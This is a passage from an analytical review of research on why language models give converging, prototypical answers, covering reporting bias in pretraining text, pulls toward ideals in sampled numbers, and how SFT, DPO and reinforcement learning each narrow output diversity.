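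The averages in the table pool eight answers from each model, while each person contributed only one. Parikh therefore ran a second comparison in which each model had one vote, for its most frequent answer. This was possible for 14 categories. The top answer received 75% of the models' votes and 34% of people's. The models' votes were about as varied as an even split among 2.2 answers, compared with 8.9 for people.

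This second comparison probably makes the models look too uniform. If every model said "oak" 60% of the time and varied its other answers, "oak" would receive 100% of the votes. Pooling is closer to the human procedure, because it gives the share we would expect if we picked one answer at random from each model. But the votes are still useful for checking whether models and people name the same examples. Of the models' votes, 92% went to an answer that at least one person also gave, but models and people had the same top answer in only 5 of the 14 categories.

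The comparison has other weaknesses. The participants knew they would be listing many examples, so they had less reason to care which one they wrote first. They were also American undergraduates from around 2004, and a broader group would probably have given more varied answers, which would widen the gap with the models. But the models' answers are unusually concentrated in the 20 shared categories, so the gap may be smaller in others.

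A small change in wording can move a category from one of the most varied in the census to one of the most concentrated, so any single percentage reflects the prompt as much as the category. The census prompt "Name a gemstone" produced diamond 30% of the time, sapphire 27% and ruby 21%. With the norms' wording, "a precious stone", 88% of the answers were diamond. Parikh used the norms' exact wording for the six categories where it differed from the census prompt, but on only 44 of the models.

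### Do longer answers converge too?

Most requests to a language model call for more than one word. *Artificial Hivemind* tested 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots, and collected 50 replies to each request from every model. It calculated the similarity of two replies from their embeddings, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, one model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, and some shared whole phrases. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

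For their comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues used replies to the same request that express different ideas, such as metaphors of time as a river and time as a thief, whereas the study used replies to unrelated requests. To identify different ideas, they had Claude Fable 5 label each reply and, separately, grouped the embeddings into clusters.

| Pairs of replies | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
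|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (labels) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (clusters) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same request, all pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* | not reported | 61% |

Two replies with a similarity of 0.8 do not necessarily contain the same idea, because between a fifth and a third of the pairs with different ideas also score above that level. One version of *Artificial Hivemind* partly acknowledges this by describing the unrelated replies as a reference for the scale rather than a matched baseline.

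Some of the original finding survives. Pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* were still two to three times as likely to exceed 0.8 as pairs with different ideas. The metaphors are stronger evidence, because counting them doesn't involve embeddings. *Artificial Hivemind* describes two main groups of metaphors about time, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver", but Schaeffer and colleagues found only the river group. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of 750 new replies from 15 models, and in 90.2% of 2,150 replies from 43 of the original models. Weaving appeared in 13.6% and 3.3%, respectively. The replies therefore didn't form two clusters, but they were hardly more varied than the paper described.

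However, replies about time were among the least varied for the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. Across all 12, the most common idea accounted for an average of 39% of the replies, which is far below 90% but still high for a request with no correct answer.

Neither study shows whether people would do any better. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and those asked for a metaphor might well choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of replies from online workers to find out, but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Some evidence comes from creativity tests, on which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett, whom Parikh cites, found that models' answers resembled one another far more than people's did.

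### Typical or ideal?

In 1985 the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou argued that people sometimes judge how typical an example is by how close it comes to an ideal, so a prototype need not be an average member of its category. If models do this too, their answers would be both too narrow and shifted towards what is desirable.

Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe tested the idea on people in *Normality: Part descriptive, part prescriptive* (2017). In one experiment, people read six descriptions for each of eight concepts, including high-school teachers, dogs, salads and vacations. One teacher might be competent but boring, and another so inspiring that all of her students succeeded. People rated how average each description was, how ideal it was, and how good, paradigmatic or prototypical an example it was. Their ratings of it as an example reflected both how average and how ideal they thought it was.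 Bear and Knobe found the same mixture in judgments of what is normal. The amount of television that people call normal tends to lie between the amounts they think are average and ideal.

In 2020 Bear, Knobe and three colleagues extended this to what comes to mind. They invented a habit called "flubbing" and showed 1,200 people 100 amounts of it, each with a health grade. Then they asked for the first number of minutes that came to mind. When low amounts had the best grades, people's answers were below their own estimates of the average, and when high amounts had the best grades, the answers were above them. There was no difference when the best grades went to amounts in the middle. The formula that fitted the answers best multiplies how common an amount $x$ is, $p(x)$, by a factor that grows with how good it is, $v(x)$:

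$$P(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{v(x)}$$

If all amounts are equally good, the formula gives the plain frequencies. Otherwise, good amounts come to mind more often than they would based on frequency alone.

#### An invented hobby

Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, gave language models almost the same test. The prompt describes a hobby called "glubbing" and lists the glubbing hours of 100 people, which average about 45, with a grade from A+ to D− for each. It then asks the model to pick a number of hours. A separate prompt asks for the average. These are GPT-4's mean answers over 100 runs:

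| Best grades go to | Average reported | Number picked |
|---|---|---|
| High amounts | 44.9 | 46.7 |
| Low amounts | 45.0 | 36.5 |
| Amounts near the average | 45.0 | 45.0 |

GPT-4 could clearly calculate the average, and it picked the average when nothing shifted its choice. The grades moved its picks in the expected direction, and instructions to avoid this did not remove the effect. But the grades lowered its picks by far more (8.5 hours) than they raised them (1.8 hours), which the theory doesn't explain. Not every model behaved this way. When low amounts had the best grades, Mixtral 8x7B's picks averaged 46.9, above the 45.2 it reported as the average. Sivaprasad and colleagues list this among their significant results even though the shift is away from the ideal.

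The picks were also much too close together. The 100 amounts have a standard deviation of 15, but GPT-3.5's picks had a standard deviation of only 6.1 when the best grades were near the average. The paper's statistical test mainly detects whether one set of numbers is higher than another, so it can miss this difference in spread.

#### Everyday quantities

The glubbing experiment shows that a model can respond to grades in a prompt. It is harder to test whether models have ideals they learned in training. Sivaprasad and colleagues first used questions from Bear's 2020 study, such as how many hours of television a person watches in a day. They asked GPT-4 separately for the average, the ideal and just a number. They counted this last number as evidence of a pull towards the ideal if it was on the same side of the average as the ideal.

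The answers themselves suggest a simpler explanation:

| Quantity | People: average | Ideal | First answer | GPT-4: average | Ideal | Number given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of TV in a day | 3.4 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Calories in a day | 2,226 | 1,900 | 1,859 | 2,400 | 2,000 | 3.7 |
| Hours of sleep in a night | 6.7 | 7.8 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 7.7 | 3.2 |
| Phone checks in a day | 28.6 | 7.7 | 16.6 | 79.4 | 22.2 | 3.6 |
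| Students who cheat on an exam (%) | 33.0 | 2.2 | 19.5 | 67.3 | 0 | 3.4 |

GPT-4 gave 3.7 for calories a day, although it had just given the average as 2,400. For 32 of the 36 quantities in the full table, its number was between 2 and 6. In another run at temperature 0, it gave exactly 3 for 30 of 40 quantities and stayed between 2 and 4 for the rest. It seems to have answered as if asked for some small number, much as it would if asked for a number from 1 to 5.

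For most of these quantities the ideal is lower than the average, so a small number will often look like a pull towards the ideal. GPT-4 put the ideal at zero for about half of them. Its numbers were on the ideal side of the average for 24 of the 36 quantities. Answering 3 to every question would have put 26 on that side.

Quantities whose ideal is higher than the average provide a fairer test, since a default small number would usually fall below the average, away from the ideal. GPT-4's number was above the average for only two of its six such quantities, cups of coffee and loads of laundry, and it estimated the average for both at about 2. Its number was below the average for exercise, sleep, carbohydrates, and fruit and vegetables. People's first answers were above the average for six of the seven such quantities in the human data.

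The same problem also undermines Sivaprasad and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4's values differ from human ones. They inferred this from the lack of correlation (−0.02) between the size of the pull in people and in GPT-4. But if GPT-4's answers were about 3 regardless of the question, there would be no correlation whatever its values were.

#### The larger test

A later version of the paper, from April 2025, expands the test to 500 concepts in ten areas and changes the question to "What is the number of hours of TV a person watches in a day?" This wording is more clearly about what people actually do, so it may well have stopped GPT-4 from giving a default number. After excluding concepts for which the prompts failed or the average equalled the ideal, 304 of GPT-4's 444 answers (68%) were on the ideal side of the average. The text mentions 15 models, but the results cover 14, with shares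 from 54% for the base version of Llama 2 7B to 78% for the tuned version of Llama 3 70B, whose base version already reached 73%. The final version, published as *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025), maintains that the pull towards the ideal appears consistently across real-world domains.

The shares are too far from 50% to be due to chance, but they don't show what causes the shift. Always answering 3 would have scored 72% on the original 36 quantities. The paper gives no sampled values for the 500 concepts, so readers can't check whether the numbers were sensible this time. Many of the concepts are again things where less is better, such as bullying, littering and drunk driving.

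Even sensible answers could produce the same result. Most people get no parking tickets in a given year, while a few get several, so the most common number is lower than the average. A model that gives the most common number will therefore answer on the ideal side of the average, even if the ideal has no influence on its answer. Reporting the results separately for concepts with an ideal above the average would help to rule out both explanations.

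A smaller experiment in the same paper is more convincing on this point. GPT-4 played a doctor and estimated recovery times in weeks for 35 lists of symptoms. Its estimates ranged from 2 to 12 weeks and tracked the averages it gave, so it was not falling back on one small number. In 26 of the 35 cases, the estimate was on the same side of the average as the ideal. In the four listed cases where the ideal was longer than the average, the estimate was also longer than the average, as the theory predicts.

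But most of the shifts are tiny. In 16 of the 25 cases the paper's table lists on the ideal side, the estimate differs from the average by half a week or less, often because the average is a figure such as 12.5 and the estimate is 12. Rounding could explain many of these shifts. Some of the averages also make little medical sense. For example, tremors, stiffness and slowed movement suggest Parkinson's disease, which does not clear up in 12 weeks.

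#### What counts as a good example

Sivaprasad and colleagues also repeated Bear and Knobe's test of teachers, dogs and vacations. GPT-4 rated each description from 0 to 7, so a habit of naming small numbers is less of a concern here. In 39 of 46 cases, its rating of how good an example something was differed from its rating of how average it was in the direction of the ideal. The size of this difference was moderately correlated with the size of the difference in people (0.33).

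In one of the clearest cases, GPT-4 rated a two-month tour of Europe, with a private limousine and a new cuisine every night, 0 for being average and 7 for being ideal. Its combined rating as an example of a vacation was 6.3. The question about whether it was a "good example", which received a 7, may have raised that rating, since "good" can refer to quality as well as typicality. But when asked how prototypical the tour was, GPT-4 still rated it 5.5. On the same question, it gave 6.5 to a five-day trip to Florida with crowded beaches, which it considered far more average. GPT-4 therefore rated both trips as prototypical vacations, even though hardly anyone takes a trip like the European tour.

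## How much of the tendency comes from pretraining?

A base model learns only from text, so any tendency to give certain answers more often must come from that text. The base models in Ansari's study also produced some numbers more often than others, although most spread their answers far more evenly than their tuned versions did.

### What a perfect predictor would answer

Pretraining penalises a model according to how little probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If continuation $x$ follows a passage with frequency $p(x)$ in the training text, and the model gives it probability $q(x)$, the average penalty is

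$$L(q) = -\sum_x p(x)\log q(x) = H(p) + \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The first term, $H(p)$, is the entropy of the text, which the model can't change. The second term is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise. The best possible base model therefore reproduces the frequencies in its text, regardless of how often things happen in the world. When many continuations are plausible, it has to spread its probability over all of them, as *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) points out.

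Text and world can be very far apart. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006 and compared some of the counts with real frequencies. They called the discrepancy reporting bias. Their figures for crashes show how large it can be:

| Type of crash | US crashes in 2006 | Share of crashes | Mentions in web text | Share of mentions |
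|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 97.7% | 1,748,832 | 66.7% |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 2.3% | 269,158 | 10.3% |
| Airplane | 83 | 0.002% | 603,933 | 23.0% |

For a crash involving one of the three, a perfect predictor of this text would give the airplane a 23% probability. A model that used the real shares would have an average penalty of 4.2 bits instead of 1.2, so training would push it away from those shares. The comparison is rough, because people also write about crashes in other years, other countries and novels, but that hardly accounts for a ten-thousandfold difference.

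Text underrepresents everyday events, by contrast. In the same text, "murdered" is almost four times as common as "breathed", and "was late" is 15 times as common as "was on time". Gordon and Van Durme explain this partly through the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that speakers give as much information as their listeners need and no more. People rarely mention that a pencil is yellow, but they might mention that one is blue. People also write about what interests them, even when it isn't surprising. For example, "won the race" is six times as common as "lost the race".

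The same argument applies to random numbers. When a writer calls a number random, a person has usually picked it, unless software generated it. A perfect predictor of such text would therefore favour the numbers that people favour. Coronado-Blázquez blames the training data for this reason, but did not count the numbers in any corpus.

Even if the argument is right, it could explain why a model has a favourite digit but not why GPT-4o chooses 7 in 97% of its answers. If 28% of the people who wrote down a random digit wrote 7, a perfect predictor would write 7 in 28% of its answers. A rate of 97% would require text in which almost everyone chose 7.

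### Do models repeat the most common words?

The simplest explanation based on text, that models name whatever word they have seen most often, does not fit most categories in the census. Parikh looked up the census answers in a word-frequency lexicon compiled from several collections of text. The models' top answer was the one most common in the lexicon in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is about three times as common as "carrot" in the lexicon, but it made up 4 of the 828 vegetable answers, while "carrot" made up 92%. "Serendipity", the favourite when models could pick any word, ranks 113th in frequency among the 122 words they gave.

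Word frequency has some influence. Within a category, models tended to give more common words more often, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. But if they drew from the same answers in proportion to word frequency, their top answer would have an average share of 12%, and its actual share was 63%. A lower temperature wouldn't explain the difference, because it would concentrate the answers on the most common word, so models asked for a vegetable would say "potato" rather than "carrot".

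The test was also biased toward the frequency explanation. It considered only words that at least one model had given, and the lexicon doesn't separate the meanings of a word, so the frequency of "rose" the flower includes uses of the verb, as in "prices rose".

This test leaves open a better version of the explanation. Because a model predicts words in context, the relevant count is how often "carrot" appears as an example of a vegetable, and "potato" may well appear mostly in recipes. Parikh did not count this. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) mentions a preliminary finding that frequency in the pretraining corpus cannot by itself predict where a model's answers converge, but gives no figures.

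Context probably also explains a change in how models handle colours. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that language models' mistakes about the colours of objects were correlated with the reporting bias in text. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested much larger models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, on the typical colours of objects, and concluded that very large models can overcome some of this bias without seeing images. This is consistent with the formula above, because a model that uses context well can predict how people answer a question about bananas, even if writers rarely say that a banana is yellow. Sentences about something else can also imply ordinary facts. In Gordon and Van Durme's example, "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs.

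Countries show even more clearly that being mentioned often doesn't make something a good answer. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training text of OLMo 2, a model whose pretraining data is public. A few, including the United States and France, appear very often, while most appear far less. Yet in the census, France is a common answer and the United States is a very rare one.

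Studies of other choices disagree about how much frequency matters:

- *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) asked an OLMo model to rate how popular people, places and other entities are on a scale from 0 to 1,000. It attributes the ratings to how often each entity appears in the training text, which was itself strongly correlated with popularity on Wikipedia.
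- *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found a strong preference for popular options in multiple-choice questions. The preference appeared in every model family tested and persisted in Qwen2.5 models that differed 64-fold in size. The paper suggests that the differences between families come from their pretraining text, but this is a guess.
- *Characterizing Bias* (2025) looked at how often models chose each of 352 Mainland Chinese and Taiwanese names. For most models, this had no significant relationship with how often the name appears in Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages.

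The first two results are less relevant to prototypical answers than they seem. A question about popularity is almost a question about frequency, and in a multiple-choice test a model may default to a familiar name when it hasn't learned the answer. In the census, by contrast, every model has learned both "potato" and "carrot". This evidence fits reasonably well with Parikh's interpretation that frequency affects which words are available to a model, while something else determines which of them it produces.

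### What base models already favour

A base model's own probabilities are more informative about pretraining than word counts, which are indirect evidence. Parikh measured these probabilities with a question-and-answer prompt. For each of 96 categories, Parikh took the roughly six answers most popular among the 105 models and checked which one the base model gave the highest probability. It was the 105 models' most popular answer in 56% to 68% of categories, depending on the base model, compared with 17% expected from random rankings.

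Most of the census's favourites were therefore ahead of their main rivals before any post-training. But when Parikh sampled from the base models, they usually gave other answers. The 32-billion-parameter base version of OLMo 3.1 gave the top answer 23% of the time, and its answers had an average entropy of 3.19 bits, which is about as varied as an even choice among nine options. Llama 3.1 8B, the base model for the Tülu 3 assistant, gave the top answer only 5% of the time. Part of this variety is spurious, because base models continue a document and don't always answer the question.

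A model's most probable answer can be far more likely than any other and still be rare. Suppose a model gives "oak" a probability of 10% and each of 90 other trees 1%. Oak would always rank first, because it is ten times as probable as any other tree, but nine answers in ten would be a different tree. The entropy would be 6.3 bits, close to the maximum of 6.5. Ansari's base models are a milder case, since their answers were nearly uniform but they still gave some numbers more often than others.

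Parikh's ranking test also compares only six or so candidate words, so it can't show whether the base model would have preferred some other word. For example, the OLMo 3.1 base model never gave "serendipity" in 199 answers to "Pick a word", so if pretraining left any preference for it over all other words, that preference was too weak to show up in those answers.

#### One model, many favourites

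A base model's answers may also look evenly spread because it has several strong preferences that cancel out. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) asked two base models for random numbers and started the reply with 100 different openings, ranging from a drum roll and "Your lucky number is:" to "According to my calculations, the number is". They collected 2,000 valid answers for each opening on each of 15 tasks, such as naming a digit or rolling a die. The results varied greatly with the opening. On the digit task, one opening produced a clear peak at 7 and another strongly favoured 1.

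This makes sense if a model's prediction averages over the kinds of document it could be continuing. Suppose an opening is equally likely to come from any of ten kinds of writer, each of whom gives a different favourite digit 55% of the time and every other digit 5% of the time. The correct prediction is 10% for each digit (0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 5%), although no writer chooses evenly. If the opening pointed to one kind of writer, that writer's favourite would be the most likely digit. Nobody has shown that this is why Ansari's base models were so even, but the possibility makes an even distribution from one prompt weak evidence that a model has no favourites.

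Fortier and colleagues found a similar effect with metaphors. They asked three base models to complete sentences such as "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", 100 times for each of five topics. With this plain prompt the metaphors were varied, and time could be anything from a rubber band to a worm. They then put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same sentence, as if an assistant were replying. These were the most common images, with their shares:

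| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river (87%) | thief (85%) | thief (76%) |
| Doubt | shadow (51%) | shadow (30%) | shadow (37%) |
| Language | bridge (21%) | bridge (56%) | bridge (43%) |
| Hope | light (33%) | candle (29%) | lighthouse (34%) |
| Nostalgia | time machine (30%) | blanket (31%) | ghost (16%) |

These models had no post-training, and the added words don't mention rivers or thieves. Llama 3.1 8B is also the base model that gave the census's top answer only 5% of the time, so how varied its answers seem depends heavily on the task and the prompt.

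Examples in the prompt could have the same effect. When Fortier and colleagues showed Llama three well-known metaphors before asking about time, 82% of its answers were rivers and 17% were thieves. After three less conventional metaphors, involving a library, a garden and a kettle, the share of rivers fell to 27%, and the answers other than rivers and thieves included 26 different images. This is weaker evidence than the assistant prompt, because a model trained to predict text is likely to follow three clichés with a fourth. The contrast with the plain prompt is also less reliable than it seems. The plain prompt's output was so messy that the software sometimes failed to identify the image, which may have made the answers look more varied than they were.

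Fortier and colleagues conclude that convergence may arise naturally from the way language models learn. Their experiment shows that the stock answers are present after pretraining, but not whether they come from the learning process itself or from chatbot text in the training data. Parikh notes that models now train on a web that increasingly consists of text generated by other models. Chatbots often begin with phrases like "Sure! Happy to help.", so a base model trained on chatbot transcripts might correctly predict that a chatbot's metaphor comes next. Fortier and colleagues raise a version of this possibility when they suggest that Qwen3 may have converged more readily because its pretraining included more assistant-style examples. To separate the two sources, one could repeat the test on a base model trained only on text from before ChatGPT's release in 2022.

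### What models write when given no topic

If models carry strong defaults from their training text, those defaults should be easiest to see when the prompt asks for nothing in particular. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, collected 256,000 texts from 16 open-weight models. They prompted the models with 36 short openings, such as "Actually," and "This article presents," and left out the chat template, which normally marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins.

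The texts ranged widely, with 123 subjects appearing at least 50 times each, but each model family had its own habits. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6%. Llama's most frequent subject was literature, at 9.1%. DeepSeek models wrote about religion in 4.6% of their texts, compared with less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS. Qwen models often produced multiple-choice exam questions.

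Kwon and Zou suspect that Qwen's training included a lot of exam questions, and that the mathematics and programming found in every model family reflect the importance of those subjects in benchmarks. Both ideas are plausible, but all 16 models had been through post-training, which for many developers includes large amounts of mathematics and code. We therefore can't tell from the study how much of GPT-OSS's tendency toward programming comes from pretraining.

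Kwon and Zou's results show that post-training leaves much of the earlier variety in place. When they asked tuned models for a metaphor about time with the usual chat template, the answers mostly fell into the river and weaver groups that *Artificial Hivemind* had described. Without the template, the same models also called time a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow. Fortier and colleagues did the reverse by making a base model sound like an assistant, which narrowed its metaphors.

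G. and Lindsey found that the tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B had a median entropy of 0.02 nats per token when writing its own chat replies and 1.74 nats when reading ordinary web text without a chat template. The two kinds of text differ in other ways too, but the higher entropy on web text shows that the model still makes broad predictions outside its role as an assistant.

Models seem to become more alike when they are explicitly invited to choose. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) told 20 models to write about anything they wanted, in any format, and collected 20 essays from each. The form varied from model to model, but the models gravitated towards the same abstract keywords. When the same models received the open-ended prompt with access to a computer and the web, their most frequent subjects included the Mandelbrot set, a famous fractal, and the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation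 played on a grid. Neither subject can be anywhere near the most common in web text.

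## At which stage of post-training do the answers narrow?

Post-training made all 15 of Ansari's models less uniform, but a before-and-after comparison can't show which stage is responsible. For that, researchers need checkpoints, the copies of a model saved after each stage. Most developers keep theirs private, so much of the evidence comes from OLMo and Tülu 3, two model families from the Allen Institute for AI. Their public checkpoints cover the base model, SFT, preference tuning with DPO, and finally reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

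Studies of these checkpoints disagree about where the narrowing happens, partly because they measure different things.

### Distance from a stated target

Jang and colleagues told models to draw at random from five stated distributions and called each model 200 times per distribution. The table shows the total variation distance between the answers and the stated distribution for three tuned models. The last column shows the score of a hypothetical model that always gives the most likely answer, or one of the most likely answers if several tie.

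| Target | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Always the likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even choice among five numbers | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Fair coin | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70/30 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 40/10/0/10/40 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 50/20/10/10/10 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average, tuned model | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Average, base model | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 | |

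Qwen2.5's distances are the same as those of a model that never varies its answer. Mistral did even worse on the fourth target, which means it often gave options that should have been rare or absent. The base models were much closer on average, though they still missed both uneven five-way targets by 0.30 or more. Post-training did improve one result, reducing Llama's distance from the 70/30 target from 0.15 to 0.02.

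Public descriptions of this Mistral model mention SFT but no RLHF, yet its average distance more than doubled. If those descriptions are complete, narrowing doesn't require preference tuning, and raters' preference for familiar text (typicality bias) can't fully explain it.

Further training alone does not seem to narrow the answers. Qwen2.5-Coder is the Qwen2.5 base model with continued pretraining on trillions of tokens that were not instructions. Its average distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203 and far better than the tuned model's 0.540.

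Jang and colleagues also varied the amount of post-training directly. Training changes a model's parameters from $\theta_{\text{base}}$ to $\theta_{\text{tuned}}$, and they built versions in between and slightly beyond:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is the base model, at 1 it is the tuned model, and at 1.25 every change from base to tuned is a quarter larger. With the same prompt throughout, the distance rose from 0.198 to 0.459 and then to 0.519 for Qwen2.5, and from 0.236 to 0.317 and then to 0.410 for the SFT stage of OLMo 2.

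In OLMo 2, the average distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. SFT and DPO added about the same amount. Each stage starts from the model the previous one produced, so these figures don't show what DPO would do by itself. The increase after DPO may not be specific to it, because enlarging the SFT update by a quarter had almost exactly the same effect.

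### Agreement with other models

Parikh asked each checkpoint the 96 census questions 20 times and scored the answers against those of the 105 models. The table shows the average surprisal in bits, then the share of answers that matched the 105 models' most common answer to each question.

| Stage | OLMo 3.1 32B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.88 (23%) | 5.82 (25%) | 8.69 (5%) |
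| SFT | 2.44 (54%) | 3.74 (37%) | 5.62 (22%) |
| DPO | 2.18 (58%) | 3.36 (43%) | 5.75 (19%) |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.15 (57%) | 3.26 (42%) | 5.92 (18%) |

In all three, the answers narrow by far the most during SFT. In Tülu 3, the later stages moved the answers slightly away from those of other models.

But part of the first step is the model learning to answer the question, since a base model's irrelevant replies also get a high surprisal. Parikh's ranking test of popular answers avoids this problem. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the census favourite ranked first in 68% of categories both before and after SFT, though its average share of the popular answers' combined probability rose from 44% to 58%. That increase is much smaller than the drop from 5.88 to 2.44 bits suggests.

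### How SFT could select an answer

Samanta and colleagues compare post-training to a liquid crystallising around a seed. After SFT, all 100 openings gave nearly the same distribution, though they had given varied ones in the base models. This distribution was close to one that the base model had already produced with a particular opening, which Samanta and colleagues call the seed.

They identify the seed by calculating the mean squared difference $d$ between distributions and choosing the base distribution with the smallest average difference from those after SFT. They then calculate a ratio:

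$$r = \frac{\text{largest } d \text{ between the seed and any SFT distribution}}{\text{largest } d \text{ between the seed and any base distribution}}$$

A low ratio means the SFT distributions are concentrated around the seed while the base distributions are still spread out. The ratio dropped sharply in both OLMo 2 and Tülu 3.

They argue that DPO and reinforcement learning then consolidate the choice. To test this, they took the smallest set of answers that made up 90% of the seed and tracked the total probability of that set. By the end of post-training, it had risen to 1.43 times the base level in OLMo 2 and 1.28 times in Tülu 3. For random numbers from 1 to 500, however, probability did not concentrate on the seed's most common answers.

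This would explain why Ansari's base models predicted the favourites of their tuned versions so poorly. SFT may settle on a distribution that Ansari's prompt didn't bring out. But Samanta and colleagues chose the seed after seeing the SFT results, and with 100 widely spread candidates, one could be fairly close by chance. Choosing the seed before fine-tuning would be a much stronger test.

Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 that showed it how to write a metaphor. None of the 30 used the five test topics or the images that models usually produce for them. The fine-tuned model still produced one image clearly more often than any other for every topic except hope, so those images can't have come from the metaphor examples.

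Next, they added one metaphor per topic to the training data and tested the model with the same wording. The added image made up 48% to 92% of the answers if it was already the model's most common one, but only 1% to 12% if it was the sixth most common. Food images had no effect. After training on an example that compared time to a sandwich, the model never mentioned sandwiches and described time as a river in 48% of its answers.

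SFT can teach a model an unusual answer, though this takes more repetition than a familiar answer would. The amount needed isn't unrealistic. In Fortier and colleagues' experiments, the model learned the sandwich metaphor when the training data contained five to seven copies of it, which is less than 1% of the examples. Their conclusion that SFT can amplify a preference but not introduce one is therefore too strong.

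### Variety of meaning

For longer replies, Fortier and colleagues collected 50 replies to each of the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, using OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 checkpoints. After SFT, the average similarity was already above 0.7 for most requests, and DPO and reinforcement learning raised it only modestly. Nearly the same requests had the most uniform replies at every stage. The test left out the base models, so we can't tell from it how much of the similarity SFT added. A similarity of 0.7 is also unremarkable, since Schaeffer and colleagues found a median of about 0.7 for replies that expressed different ideas.

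Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, did include the base model. They followed three versions of OLMo 3 7B that all descend from the same one. On 15 tasks, including summaries, code and stories, they collected 16 answers per prompt and measured how far apart the answers' embeddings were. These are the shares of the base model's variety that remained:

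| Version | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | no SFT | no DPO | 93% |

The Think version learned from 2.3 million worked solutions written by just two other models. The Instruct version started from Think's SFT checkpoint and learned from another 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. This second round of SFT therefore raised variety from 38% to 62%, so SFT can also widen the range of a model's answers. DPO then removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think, which had little left.

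Karouzos and colleagues plausibly attribute these differences to the training data, but the two versions also differ in their starting point and DPO examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the SFT data. They did rule out the written reasoning as the cause, because forcing the Think models to answer without it made their answers less accurate but about as uniform as before.

Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping, because wrong answers add variety. The RL-Zero models solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only correct answers. On one coding test, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all of it had come from removing errors. On a test of following instructions, 83% remained. On stories, which have no correct answer to check,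 Think and Instruct both lost 63% of the base model's variety, although an automated judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, attributes the narrowing to DPO rather than SFT. Liu asked models 200 factual questions, ten times each, and grouped answers that shared enough pairs of letters. The main evidence comes from Zephyr, an assistant built on Mistral 7B. All ten answers fell into one group for 0% of questions with the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO.

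Those percentages correspond to zero, three and eight questions. The average number of groups across all 200 questions fell from 9.28 to 8.63 with SFT and to 8.01 with DPO, so the two stages contributed about equally. In Tülu 3, the average fell from 9.46 to 9.02 with SFT and then recovered to 9.31. Liu's most dramatic result is for Qwen3 14B, whose average fell from 9.26 to 3.58, but its developer has not published an SFT checkpoint, so the drop can't be divided between stages. The answers were also very short, and in a smaller test of the tuned Qwen3 model, raising the limit from 40 to 200 tokens cut the share of questions with a single group from 32% to 8%.

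### Why the results differ

The figures are easier to compare as shares of the total change between the base model and the final one:

| Study | What it measures | Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | Distance from a stated target | OLMo 2 | 41% | 44% | 15% |
| Parikh | Agreement with other models | OLMo 3.1 32B | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Parikh | Agreement with other models | OLMo 3 7B | 81% | 15% | 4% |
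| Karouzos and colleagues | Variety of meaning | OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 58% | 35% | 8% |
| Liu | Number of different answers | Zephyr 7B | 51% | 49% | no such stage |

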